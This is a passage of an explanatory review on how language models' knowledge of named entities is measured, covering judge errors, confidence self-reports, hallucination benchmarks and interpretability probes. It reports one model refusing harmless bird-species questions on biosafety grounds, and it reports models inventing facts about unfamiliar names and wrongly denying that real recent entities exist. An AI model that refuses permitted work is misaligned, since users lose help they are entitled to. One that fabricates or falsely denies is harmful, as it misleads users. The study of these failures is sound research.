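Li and Shi put 45 invented entities through the same procedure. Invented papers, which had descriptive titles, scored 0.06, while invented people and tools scored at most 0.02. Only four of the entities were papers, so a single easily guessed title could have produced the entire 0.06. Many Wikipedia titles are also descriptive, so a test that uses them would need many more invented controls of each kind.

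NameRank measures how often models know something, and its floor measures how often the judge gives credit by mistake or for a lucky guess. These low scores are not false-alarm rates. A model that writes a detailed biography for every invented person also scores 0, because none of its facts is true. To learn how often a model fabricates, the tester must separately count the invented names that the model describes as real.

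For real names, grading answers with three outcomes is more informative than grading them with two. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of short factual questions, grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. On the earlier SimpleQA figures, o4-mini would score 0.24 and gpt-5-thinking-mini 0.30, although o4-mini got slightly more questions right.

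Li and Shi also tried four wordings of their question on 136 entities, and the overall share of credited answers stayed between 50 and 53 per cent. Wording made a much larger difference in PhantomBench, but the two results are compatible, because PhantomBench counts how often a model answers as if a name were real, while NameRank counts true facts. Li and Shi's four wordings were all open questions that allowed "unknown", so their result doesn't show whether asking models to guess would produce more true facts.

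### Why similarity rewards invention

Measuring how closely an answer resembles the reference would take fewer resources. A common way to do this is to convert both texts into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculate how similar the lists are. Li and Shi did this for about 128,000 answers that were not refusals. Answers that had earned credit had an average similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for those that had not. The two groups overlapped so much that no cut-off could separate them.

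True and false biographies of a computer scientist both mention a university, a doctorate, a subfield and some publications, so most of the text matches in meaning even if every name and date is wrong. The few words that would show real knowledge have little effect on the score, and a fluent invention does nearly as well as a correct answer.

Scoring an answer by how much of the reference it covers has a similar weakness. Li and Shi did this in an earlier version of their study and found that models seemed to know more about the makers of software when the question named the software, but the models were only repeating that name. Under the stricter rule, the average gain across 11 people was −0.01. Models had also seemed to know more about people with Chinese names when asked in Chinese, because those answers were longer, but this effect nearly vanished under the stricter rule too.

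### What can go wrong with a model as judge

Strict matching can mark correct answers as wrong. When Cacioli had people check a sample of his automatic scoring, they found it had missed 30 per cent of the correct answers, mostly because the list of accepted answers was incomplete or the model's answer was wordy. It had accepted only 1.3 per cent of the wrong ones. The main reason to use a language model as judge is that it can recognise a paraphrase, but it introduces errors of its own.

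*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a judge scored explicit refusals as correct about 88 per cent of the time, which distorted the results for one model, Gemma-4. A second judge that had to choose between "refuse", "correct" and "incorrect" revealed the problem.

Li and Shi had three models judge the same 538 answers. Gemini gave credit to 57 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6 to 58 per cent and GPT-5.1 to only 42 per cent. All three put the groups of entities in the same order, so the order of familiar and obscure names seems reliable, but the size of the gap between them depends on the judge. Gemini scored well-known AI methods at 0.95 and little-known researchers at 0.42, while GPT-5.1 scored them at 0.77 and 0.18. Li and Shi describe GPT-5.1's strictness as a fairly uniform shift, but the drop was larger for the researchers.

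**Gaps in the reference.** *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) examines 26 correct answers that were marked wrong because of a dataset's reference answers. On average, judges given only the references scored these answers about 0.3 out of 1, while judges also given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. Correct answers about obscure names are particularly at risk, because the reference may omit a fact that the model has learned, and the judge may not have learned it either.

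Grading errors also affect measures of confidence. Suppose a model is 100 per cent sure of a correct answer that the grader marks as wrong. Its Brier penalty is 1 instead of 0, and a method that lowers its confidence to 72 per cent appears to be an improvement. In a pilot with 141 answers, Feng and colleagues used exact matching to choose between ways of adjusting confidence. The chosen methods beat the model's raw confidence by 0.239 Brier points when scored with the matching labels, but were 0.103 points worse than it when scored with human labels on the same answers. On fresh questions they were 0.017 points worse, a difference that could have been due to chance.

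**Inflated scores for obscure names.** Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how a judge's mistakes distort a score. Let q₁ be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects, and θ the true share of correct answers. The share that the judge accepts is then

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7, a model that is right about 10 per cent of obscure names appears to be right about 36 per cent, since most of the accepted answers are wrong ones that the judge let through. A tester can reverse the calculation:

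θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With the same judge, a raw score of 30 per cent corresponds to a true score of zero. Lee and colleagues calculate that in this case the tester would need people to label about 200 answers to narrow the confidence interval to less than 10 percentage points, even if the judge graded an unlimited number.

Invented names provide part of this information without extra checking, since any credit for a specific fact about them is a mistake. Li and Shi's controls suggest that their judge rejects at least 98 per cent of answers about invented people. It may do worse on false claims about real people, because those can be close to the truth.

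A correction estimated from one model's answers may not suit another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measures a judge's quality by J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. When Fiedler applied one shared correction to two models, the less accurate one came out clearly ahead. People should therefore label a sample of answers from each model, with enough obscure names to show whether the judge is equally reliable on those.

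## How far a model's stated confidence can be trusted on famous and obscure names

When the leading models of 2026 compare an invented name with one they know, they almost never claim to know more about the invented one. They are less reliable on obscure and very recent names, which they sometimes deny knowing. How much they claim to know also seems to depend heavily on a name's general fame, and it is unclear how much it reflects what the particular model has stored.

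### Four ways to obtain a confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for a number: "How sure are you, from 0 to 100 per cent, that the Dock Hill miners' strike was a real event?" This question can be put to any chatbot, but the model generates the number as it does any other text, so it may not match the model's chance of being right. Münch and colleagues used a coarser version of this method when they collected ratings for bacteria.

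A tester can instead show the model a proposed answer, offer the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and read the probability of each letter. If (A) has a probability of 0.6 and (B) has 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens, the model's confidence in the answer is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75 per cent. This requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial chatbots don't provide.

Someone with access to a model's weights can add an extra output and train it to estimate, before the model writes anything, how likely the model is to answer a question correctly.

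The tester can also ask which of two names the model knows more about. Enough comparisons produce a ranking that doesn't depend on whether one model's "80 per cent" means the same as another's. However, the ranking doesn't show which names the model doesn't know, unless the model may also answer "neither".

### The 2022 starting point

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. In the true-or-false method, a model answered a question and then estimated the chance that its answer was true. Answers that the largest model rated more than 50 per cent likely to be true were far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

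Without worked examples in the prompt, the method produced confidences that clustered near 50 per cent and were poorly calibrated. Adding twenty examples improved the calibration but did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped. For instance, a model asked about the third president of the United States might see "Thomas Jefferson" twice among its attempts before judging "James Monroe". To test a name the same way, a tester could collect five of the model's descriptions of it, show the model all five, and ask whether a particular one is true.

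They trained the estimate of "I know this" in three steps:

1. The model answered each trivia question 30 times.
2. If 20 answers were right and 10 wrong, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "known" and 10 times with the label "unknown".
3. The model, with its extra output, learned to predict those labels from the question.

The table gives the AUROC for separating questions the 52-billion-parameter model could answer from those it couldn't. The second version of the estimate was trained on the first four kinds of question, but not on the maths problems.

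| Questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

An estimate trained on one subject can be much less useful on another. It was also often badly calibrated there, usually too low. So a tester who trains an estimate on questions about films should check it again before using it on questions about bacteria.

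Lucky guesses can also inflate the estimate. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to the researcher Owain Evans, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about 75 per cent of the time if it picks a number at random. A model can also get an obscure person's nationality right by guessing.

Two of the problems they found matter especially for invented names. First, when "none of the above" replaced one of the options in a multiple-choice test, accuracy fell sharply, and the largest model chose the new option too rarely even after 20 examples. "No such thing exists" is a similar kind of answer. Second, the model was overconfident after training with human feedback. Dividing its log-odds by 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. On a question with two options, that lowers a confidence of 99 per cent to 86 per cent.

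### Does the model know itself, or only what is hard?

A model could predict its own success from how hard a question is for everybody, without examining its own knowledge. It might have learned, for example, that questions about village priests are hard and questions about presidents are easy. Kadavath and colleagues raised this possibility and compared two models of similar ability that had been trained on different text. Each model predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, but the effect was small.

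Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, removed differences in fame by testing models on invented people. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on the diaries of thousands of these people. Each diary had one to eight entries, and each entry was a separate document. They then asked the models to recall all of one person's entries in order. They counted an answer as correct only if it had the right number of entries and no mistakes in any of them.

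Small models produced a seemingly random number of entries, sometimes omitting some and sometimes inventing others. Larger ones learned to stop at the right number. They could not have worked out from the fame of the name "Tom" whether he had written two entries or seven, so the information must have come from training on his diary. But the models had also been trained on the same kind of question for 90 per cent of the diarists. The experiment shows that a model can learn to report how much it has stored, but does not show that an ordinary chatbot does so when asked.

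Some models contradict themselves when the question changes. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (February 2026) reports that the original model correctly answered "lignite" when asked directly about a type of brown, fibrous coal, but replied that it didn't know when the question began by asking whether it knew the answer. In another example, it replied that it didn't know when asked directly, then gave a detailed wrong answer when asked whether it knew. Further training made the two replies agree in both cases. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the contradictions are, but they are a reason not to treat "Do you know X?" as a substitute for asking about X.

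### NameRank's experiment on self-reports

Li and Shi tested self-reports by asking GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare pairs of names. They used 400 real entities, chosen to range from almost unknown to famous, and 30 invented ones. Each name came with the same short description as in the main NameRank test.

The models had to say which entity in each pair they knew more specific, verifiable facts about. They could answer A, B, EQUAL if they knew both about equally well, or NEITHER if they recognised neither. Of the 3,350 pairs, 2,200 had two fairly well-recognised names, 500 had a recognised name and one that hardly any model knew, 250 had two obscure names, and 400 had at least one invented name. A tenth of the pairs appeared again in reverse order, and the models gave the same verdict 85 to 90 per cent of the time.

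Li and Shi turned the verdicts into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each name a strength, π, and sets the chance that name i beats name j at

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A name with strength 3 should therefore beat a name with strength 1 three times out of four. The software estimates the strengths that best fit all the verdicts. Li and Shi used a version that allows for EQUAL verdicts. They treated NEITHER as an abstention and left it out.

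They then used a rank correlation to compare this ranking with the entities' NameRank scores, which measure recognition. The correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with recognition by all 36 models | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Correlation with the model's own scores on names it knew | 0.04 | −0.06 | −0.09 |
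| Chose the known name over an unknown one | 74% | 63% | 72% |
| Chose the unknown name | 12% | 14% | 9% |
| Abstained | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Preferred an invented name to a known one | 1 of 232 | 0 of 241 | 0 of 211 |

A combined ranking from all three models correlated at about 0.83 with measured recognition. Averaging alone can't explain such a large improvement over the separate rankings. The three rankings correlated at about 0.90 with one another, so if each correlated at about 0.57 with recognition, their average should correlate with it at only about 0.59. The combined figure may come from a different selection of names, and the separate figures are a safer guide to any one model.

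Each model's ranking agreed with general fame (about 0.6) but hardly at all with the model's own record on names it demonstrably knew. Li and Shi infer that the models' self-reports draw on how widely known a name is in their training text.

### What else could explain the result

The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scores are a poor measure of how much information a model has about each scientist. Each score comes from a single answer of about 150 words, which is too short to distinguish a scientist the model could write a book about from one it could write only a page about.

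The scores also depend on the reference answer. Li and Shi found that a model's scores correlated at 0.60 to 0.71 with the average score of all the models that knew the same name. They attribute this mainly to the references, because a precise, detailed reference is harder to match than a general one. A model could therefore rank its own knowledge correctly and still show almost no correlation with these scores. Li and Shi acknowledge that the scores can't be used to compare depth of knowledge across entities, and that relying on one answer per name adds noise.

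Agreement between models from different companies isn't conclusive either. All three models learned from much of the same public text, so they probably have a lot of information about the same people. Their self-reports would then be similar even if they were perfectly accurate.

The most informative comparison used pairs in which a model knew the less famous name but not the more famous one. A model relying only on fame should have chosen the more famous name, but the models did so in at most 9 per cent of these pairs. GPT-5.5 chose the name it knew in 65 per cent of cases and the other two did so in 36 per cent. Most of the remaining answers were abstentions. So the models seem to have some access to whether they know a name, as well as a sense of its fame. However, the three models had only 26, 14 and 69 such pairs, and some names differed in fame by as little as two models out of 36.

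The result for invented names is stronger. In 684 comparisons between an invented name and one the models knew, they chose the invented name once. When both names were invented, the models answered NEITHER in 95 to 100 per cent of cases, so they did not show the reluctance to choose "none of the above" that Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022. However, the experiment used only 30 invented names, and a preference for a known name doesn't show that a model can tell an invented name from a real one it has barely encountered. The experiment also asked directly about knowledge, whereas the riskiest PhantomBench questions assume the entity exists.

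### Bacteria and birds

One part of the bacterial test described earlier uses only real names. In this part, explained in the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research's *Web-Aligned Knowledge*, models rate their knowledge of thousands of species as limited, moderate or extensive, and the researchers correlate those ratings with the number of Google results for each species. A model that claims extensive knowledge of every species will do badly because its ratings never vary.

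But a strong correlation between a model's ratings and the number of web results would not show that the ratings reflect what the model has learned. Web presence measures fame, so this test rewards a model for basing its ratings on fame, the habit that Li and Shi suspected in their three models. If a model had learned a lot about a species with 40 results and nothing about one with 4,000, rating its knowledge of them accurately would lower its score.

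To test whether the model's ratings reflect more than a species' fame, a tester could ask for facts about each species, such as its shape and whether it needs oxygen, and compare species with similar numbers of search results. The ratings would reflect more than fame if the model got, for example, 80 per cent of these facts right for species it rates "extensive" and 50 per cent for those it rates "limited", but not if it got about 65 per cent right for both. The same design would work for people or Wikipedia titles.

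In a small independent test in 2026, six models estimated the number of species in various bird genera, families and orders, giving low, middle and high figures instead of a rating. The true number should fall below the low figure one time in ten and above the high figure equally often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used more distinct confidence values than Claude Sonnet 5 but was worse calibrated, so precise-looking confidence is not necessarily accurate. GPT-4o seemed the best calibrated on expected calibration error only because its nearly constant confidence happened to match its nearly constant accuracy.

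The test also checked whether the answers were consistent with one another. A genus can't contain more species than its family, so a tester can spot that error without knowing the right numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the only two clear errors of this kind. The test had just 54 questions per model, too few to tell the best models apart. Claude Fable 5 has no results because it refused the questions on biosafety grounds, which can happen regardless of what a model knows.

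### Denying real names

In Li and Shi's experiment, denial was a bigger problem than invention. The three models abstained in 14 to 23 per cent of the pairs in which they knew only one of the names. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also warns that refusals can hide tens of percentage points of knowledge in heavily safety-trained models, so its estimates of how much those models know are lower bounds.

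Models can deny that a real entity exists when its name is newer than their training cutoff, because they can't tell such a name from an invented one. When the software company Opper asked four models whether Claude Fable 5 was real, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Fable 5 itself all answered no (*Is Claude Fable 5 a real model?*). Claude Fable 5 replied that Anthropic's models are called Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, and suggested that the name might be a test for hallucination. But the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) had published benchmark results for the model on 9 June 2026, so it did exist.

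The models' reasoning would have been sensible if the name had been invented, since "Fable" didn't fit the pattern they had learned. But they wrongly treated the name's absence from their training text as proof that no such model existed. A good answer would have been "I know of no such model, but it may be newer than my training." A tester should accept that answer for both invented and recent names, because otherwise the test may reward models for denying everything unfamiliar.

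A model may not recognise a name even if its training cutoff is later than the name's publication. Li and Shi found that, on average, models with cutoffs before the DeepSeek-V3 report's publication in December 2024 recognised 1 per cent of its listed authors, while models with later cutoffs recognised 12 per cent. But recognition of long-established comparison groups rose by 35 percentage points between the same two sets of models, so the newer models may have been better or more willing to answer. For the authors listed on the GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, recognition was 5 per cent among models with earlier cutoffs and 4 per cent among those with later ones.

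Li and Shi conclude that appearing in the training text is not enough for a name to be recognised. That is plausible, although comparing gains in percentage points is rough when one group starts near zero. Their test of news events also supports this conclusion. Among events with similar numbers of Wikipedia page views, recognition was 13 percentage points lower for those from 2023 than those from 2021. Later articles and books probably add to what models learn about an event, though three of the 36 models also had cutoffs in late 2023. To give a model a fair chance to have learned the names, a tester should therefore choose ones from at least a year before its cutoff.

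### Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in 2026

When a model abstains, it is in effect reporting low confidence. The AA-Omniscience benchmark shows how well models decide when to do so. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the hallucination rate is

wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

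The hallucination rate, h, is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right. The index is I = a − h(1 − a), where a is the share of right answers, so a missing figure can be calculated from the other two. The table marks figures calculated this way with "about" or "at most". The last column leaves out abstentions and partly right answers.

| Model | Date of result | Right | Wrong, of those not right | Right, of all right or wrong answers |
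|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Around January 2026 | 54% | 88% | 57% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | At most 63% | 51% | At most 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, new question set | November 2026 | 68% | About 69% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, new question set | November 2026 | About 59% | 11% | 93% |

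When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above zero, which means they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives figures for Gemini 3 Pro Preview that amount to about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon gave about five and was no less accurate.

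Changes to the test don't seem to explain that improvement. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the model that grades the answers and found that most overall scores moved by less than a point. The question set introduced in October left out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Exact comparisons across these changes are still unreliable, but the fall from 88 to 11 per cent is too large for the change in grading to explain.

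Not all other companies' models have moved in that direction. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 got more questions right than Fable 5 but also answered more of the questions it didn't know the answer to, which left its index unchanged. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 also answers more often when it is uncertain. At OpenAI, the rate fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis (2026) notes that accuracy did not fall.

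A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself mean that a model knows much. According to Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate in September 2026 was 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. In November the lowest was 4 per cent, for Gemini 4 Argon. Argon was not among the top three on the index, so it answered at most about 49 per cent of the questions correctly, fewer than Carbon. The benchmark asks for real facts, so none of these rates measures false alarms on invented names.

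Developers publish their own figures in system cards, but these can be hard to interpret. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it gave each evaluation's highest score at any level of reasoning effort, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). If a company chooses the best setting separately for accuracy and for hallucination, users may not be able to get both results at the same time. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that the system card doesn't always explain properly how OpenAI ran the evaluations.

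Independent tests can also give misleading results if models have trained on the questions. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private to check for this. Across 86 models, the average index differed by only 0.2 points between public and private questions, so memorised test answers are unlikely to explain the results.

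## Signals inside the network that mark a name as known

Researchers with access to a model's weights can examine what it computes while it processes a name, instead of asking it how confident it is. In several models, they have found internal patterns that differ between names the model can recall facts about and names it can't. By changing those patterns, they have made models refuse questions about famous people and invent facts about unknown ones. The patterns seem to reflect whether the model has stored anything about a name, so they can't by themselves distinguish an invented name from a real one the model never learned.

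### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. Activations depend on the text, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same from one question to the next. By the last token of "Michael Jordan", the activations can carry information about the whole name.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that someone trains to predict a property from activations. It usually multiplies each activation by a number of its own, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

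p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the probe's list of multipliers, and b is the constant. For example, if there are only three activations, 1, 0.5 and 2, the multipliers are 2, −1 and 0.5, and the constant is −1, then the total is 2 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5, and p is about 0.82. To train a probe for known names, a tester collects activations for names already labelled "known" or "unknown", and software adjusts w and b until p fits the labels.

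A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. This small extra network converts the activations into a much longer list in which nearly every number is zero, then tries to rebuild the original activations from it. Training penalises both rebuilding errors and numbers that aren't zero. Each position in the longer list is a *latent*, and each latent has a *direction*, the pattern it adds to the activations when it is active. The activations x are then roughly a sum of a few such patterns:

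x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

where aᵢ is how active latent i is and dᵢ is its direction. Because so few latents are active at once, many of them respond to something a person can describe, which researchers work out by reading the text that activates them.

*Steering* means changing the activations while the model runs, usually by adding a multiple of one direction, so x becomes x + αd. If this changes the model's answers, the direction can influence them. A probe can't show this because it only measures activations.

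### Latents for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that separate the names a model knows from those it doesn't. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and tested two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on facts about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

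All the names came from Wikidata, so the "unknown" ones were real too, and the labels describe what the model knows rather than what exists. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some labels are probably wrong, because a model can guess a fact correctly or know facts that the test left out.

They gave each latent a separation score:

s = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

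A latent that is active on 80 per cent of known names and 5 per cent of unknown ones would score 0.75. To find latents that work for every kind of name, they took each latent's lowest score across the four kinds and chose the latent whose lowest score was highest. This gave them a "known" latent, and reversing the subtraction gave them an "unknown" one. The best latents were in the middle layers.

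The table shows names that activate each of the two latents in the smaller Gemma model.

| "Known" latent | "Unknown" latent |
|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Michael Joordan |
| LeBron James (player) | Wilson Brown (player) |
| San Francisco | Anthon (city) |
| *12 Angry Men* | *20 Angry Men* |
| "Yellow Submarine" | "Turquoise Submarine" |

The "unknown" latent responds to misspelt and invented names as well as to obscure real ones. It was also active more often on 283 real songs released after the models' training cutoff. A model that used this signal to decide what exists would deny the existence of real things too new for its training data, as four models did when Opper asked them about Claude Fable 5.

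Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the smaller model on 100 questions about unknown names. The model already refused some of these questions, and strengthening the "unknown" latent made it refuse nearly all of them. It also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "known" latent reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously refused to discuss. When they altered the weights so that no part of the model could produce the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

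The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before any chat training, yet their latents affected refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues infer that pretraining had already taught the model to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and that chat training linked refusals to this distinction. If so, developers who train a model to abstain are partly teaching it how to use a signal it already has.

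### How recognition can affect recall

The latents may also affect whether the model retrieves a fact at all. Models move information between tokens with components called *attention heads*, and a head's attention score for a token determines how much information it takes from there. Given the words "The film *12 Angry Men* was directed by", the process seems to run as follows:

1. Early attention heads gather the parts of the title at its last token.
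2. In the middle layers, the "known" or "unknown" latent becomes active at that token.
3. Later heads carry facts about the film, such as its director, from that token to the end of the sentence.
4. The model uses those facts to predict the next word.

Ferrando and colleagues used *activation patching* to trace how information moves. They copied activations from a run with a known name into a run with an unknown one and measured how far this restored the known name's answer. They found that the attention heads that extract facts attend more to known names. Strengthening the "unknown" latent reduced this attention, even for known names, and strengthening the "known" latent increased it.

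An "unknown" signal could therefore block recall as well as trigger a refusal. Calderon and colleagues found that models sometimes fail to produce facts they have stored, and this might be one reason why, but neither study tested the connection.

The signal that separates known from unknown names had surprisingly little effect on Gemma's answers to direct questions about its knowledge. When asked "Are you sure you know" a particular player or film, Gemma tended towards "yes" even for unknown names. Steering with the latents moved the answer in the expected direction, but only slightly for unknown names.

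Recognizing a name is different from being able to answer a particular question about it. In the chat version of an earlier Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues found another latent whose activity just before the answer helped predict whether the answer would be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.73. The same latent responds in ordinary text to statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

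### A default towards refusing

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They compared Michael Jordan with Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. Haiku completed the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", but when a user asked which sport Batkin plays, its reply was an apology that it couldn't find a definite record of him.

The researchers broke down the model's activity into *features*, which are similar to latents. A group of features that promote "I can't answer" seems to be active by default in any conversation with a user. Other features respond to unfamiliar names and strengthen this default. Features for known people and topics suppress both groups. "Michael Jordan" activates these known-entity features, so the model answers "Basketball". "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate them, so the push towards refusing outweighs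 the push towards naming a sport.

Interventions mostly supported this account. Strengthening the known-entity features for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening the corresponding features for Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of a sport. But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to change the features by much more than their normal activity to get interesting effects, so the circuit is probably only part of the explanation.

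A half-familiar name can switch off the default refusal even when the model doesn't have the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. It replied that it couldn't confidently name one when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Karpathy's name activated several of the known-entity features, though less strongly than Jordan's. When the researchers weakened these features enough, the model refused to answer.

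As a made-up example, suppose the default pushes towards refusing with a strength of 10, and the question pushes towards naming a paper with a strength of 6. An unfamiliar name leaves the default at 10, so the model refuses. A half-familiar name that lowers the default to 5 lets the model answer, whether or not it remembers a paper.

If many errors arise this way, moderately well-known names could be riskier than completely unfamiliar ones. A tester could check this by plotting the share of false answers against page views and looking for a peak between the least and most viewed names. The circuit might also help explain why Tim Hua's guessing game worked, since permission to guess could weaken the default without adding any knowledge. Someone with access to the weights could compare the "can't answer" features with and without the game.

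### Flagging invented names as a model writes

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag false names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. A probe estimates the probability that each token belongs to a false detail, and a name's score is the highest probability among its tokens.

To get training data, the researchers asked models for long, detailed answers and had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name or detail. Claude labelled each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information", and the last two counted as hallucinations. A probe trained on these labels could learn to flag obscurity, because a real person with little presence on the web may get the same label as an invented one.

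The labels were also noisy in other ways. A human checker agreed with 84 per cent of a sample of 50. In a separate test on Wikipedia passages with deliberately added errors, Claude found 729 of the 904 errors (81 per cent) but also flagged 15.8 per cent of the unchanged details.

The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in the study. The "adapted" probe comes with small trainable additions to the model's weights. *Semantic entropy*, a common alternative, samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely the meanings vary.

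| Test | Plain probe | Adapted probe | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Long medical answers | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Trivia answers | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Maths solutions | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

On long factual answers, the adapted probe caught 72 per cent of the false details when set to wrongly flag 10 per cent of the supported ones. In an answer with 100 details, 20 of them false, it would catch about 14 of the false details and wrongly flag 8 of the supported ones, so more than a third of its warnings would be mistaken.

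Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop Llama-3.3-70B from answering when the probe's score for any token was too high. On SimpleQA, the model without a probe attempted about 80 per cent of the questions and got fewer than 30 per cent of those right. Stopping early made the remaining answers more reliable, but reducing hallucinations by a worthwhile amount also removed about half of the correct answers. They consider this loss too large for practical use.

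Probes trained on one model also worked on text that other models had written, with an AUROC typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. A probe on Llama can't read Mistral's internal state from when Mistral wrote the text. It may detect that Llama doesn't recognise a name, or it may pick up signs of invention in the wording. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes mostly capture general features of factuality. Such a probe can help catch errors, but a high score is weak evidence about what the model that wrote the text knows.

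Many false statements contain no invented name. Karpathy and the ImageNet paper are both real, but Haiku wrongly connected them. The labelling sometimes caught such errors by marking a longer phrase, but the method mainly targets single false details.

### Measuring whether a model treats a thing as real

Ferrando and colleagues sorted names by what the model knew about them. A study from October 2026 sorted them by whether they exist. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, measured how strongly models treat 146 entities as real:

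- 50 real ones, such as Marie Curie and Mount Everest;
- 49 well-known fictional ones, such as Sherlock Holmes and Narnia;
- 47 made-up ones, such as Caldrin Opley and Brindlemoor, for which a web search found no match.

Each group included people, AI systems, companies, places and objects.

They gave a model the start of an answer, such as "Is Narnia real or fictional? It is", and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. The score is the probability of "real" divided by the sum of the two probabilities, as in the true-or-false method of measuring confidence. They adjusted for answers of different lengths and averaged the score over seven wordings and several system prompts, which are instructions that come before a conversation.

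They also trained probes on 1,600 true and false statements about unrelated topics, such as translations and which of two numbers is larger. They then applied the probes to statements such as "Narnia exists in the real world", reversing the score for statements that deny existence. The table shows the gap between the average scores of real and unreal entities, in percentage points.

| Measure | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B |
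|---|---|---|
| Question, real minus made-up | 87.4 | 78.0 |
| Question, real minus fictional | 84.8 | 86.5 |
| Probe, real minus made-up | 30.0 | 28.6 |

The probes produced a much smaller gap than the questions did. Scores can rank names correctly even when the gap is small, so AUROC is a fairer measure. The probes' AUROC for separating real entities from the two unreal groups combined was 0.84 on both models. The averaged question scores would have a perfect AUROC of 1, but this was guaranteed because Nutter and colleagues removed any entity that a model's average score put on the wrong side of 50 per cent. Llama's scores misplaced five entities, four of them made-up names, and Qwen's misplaced none.

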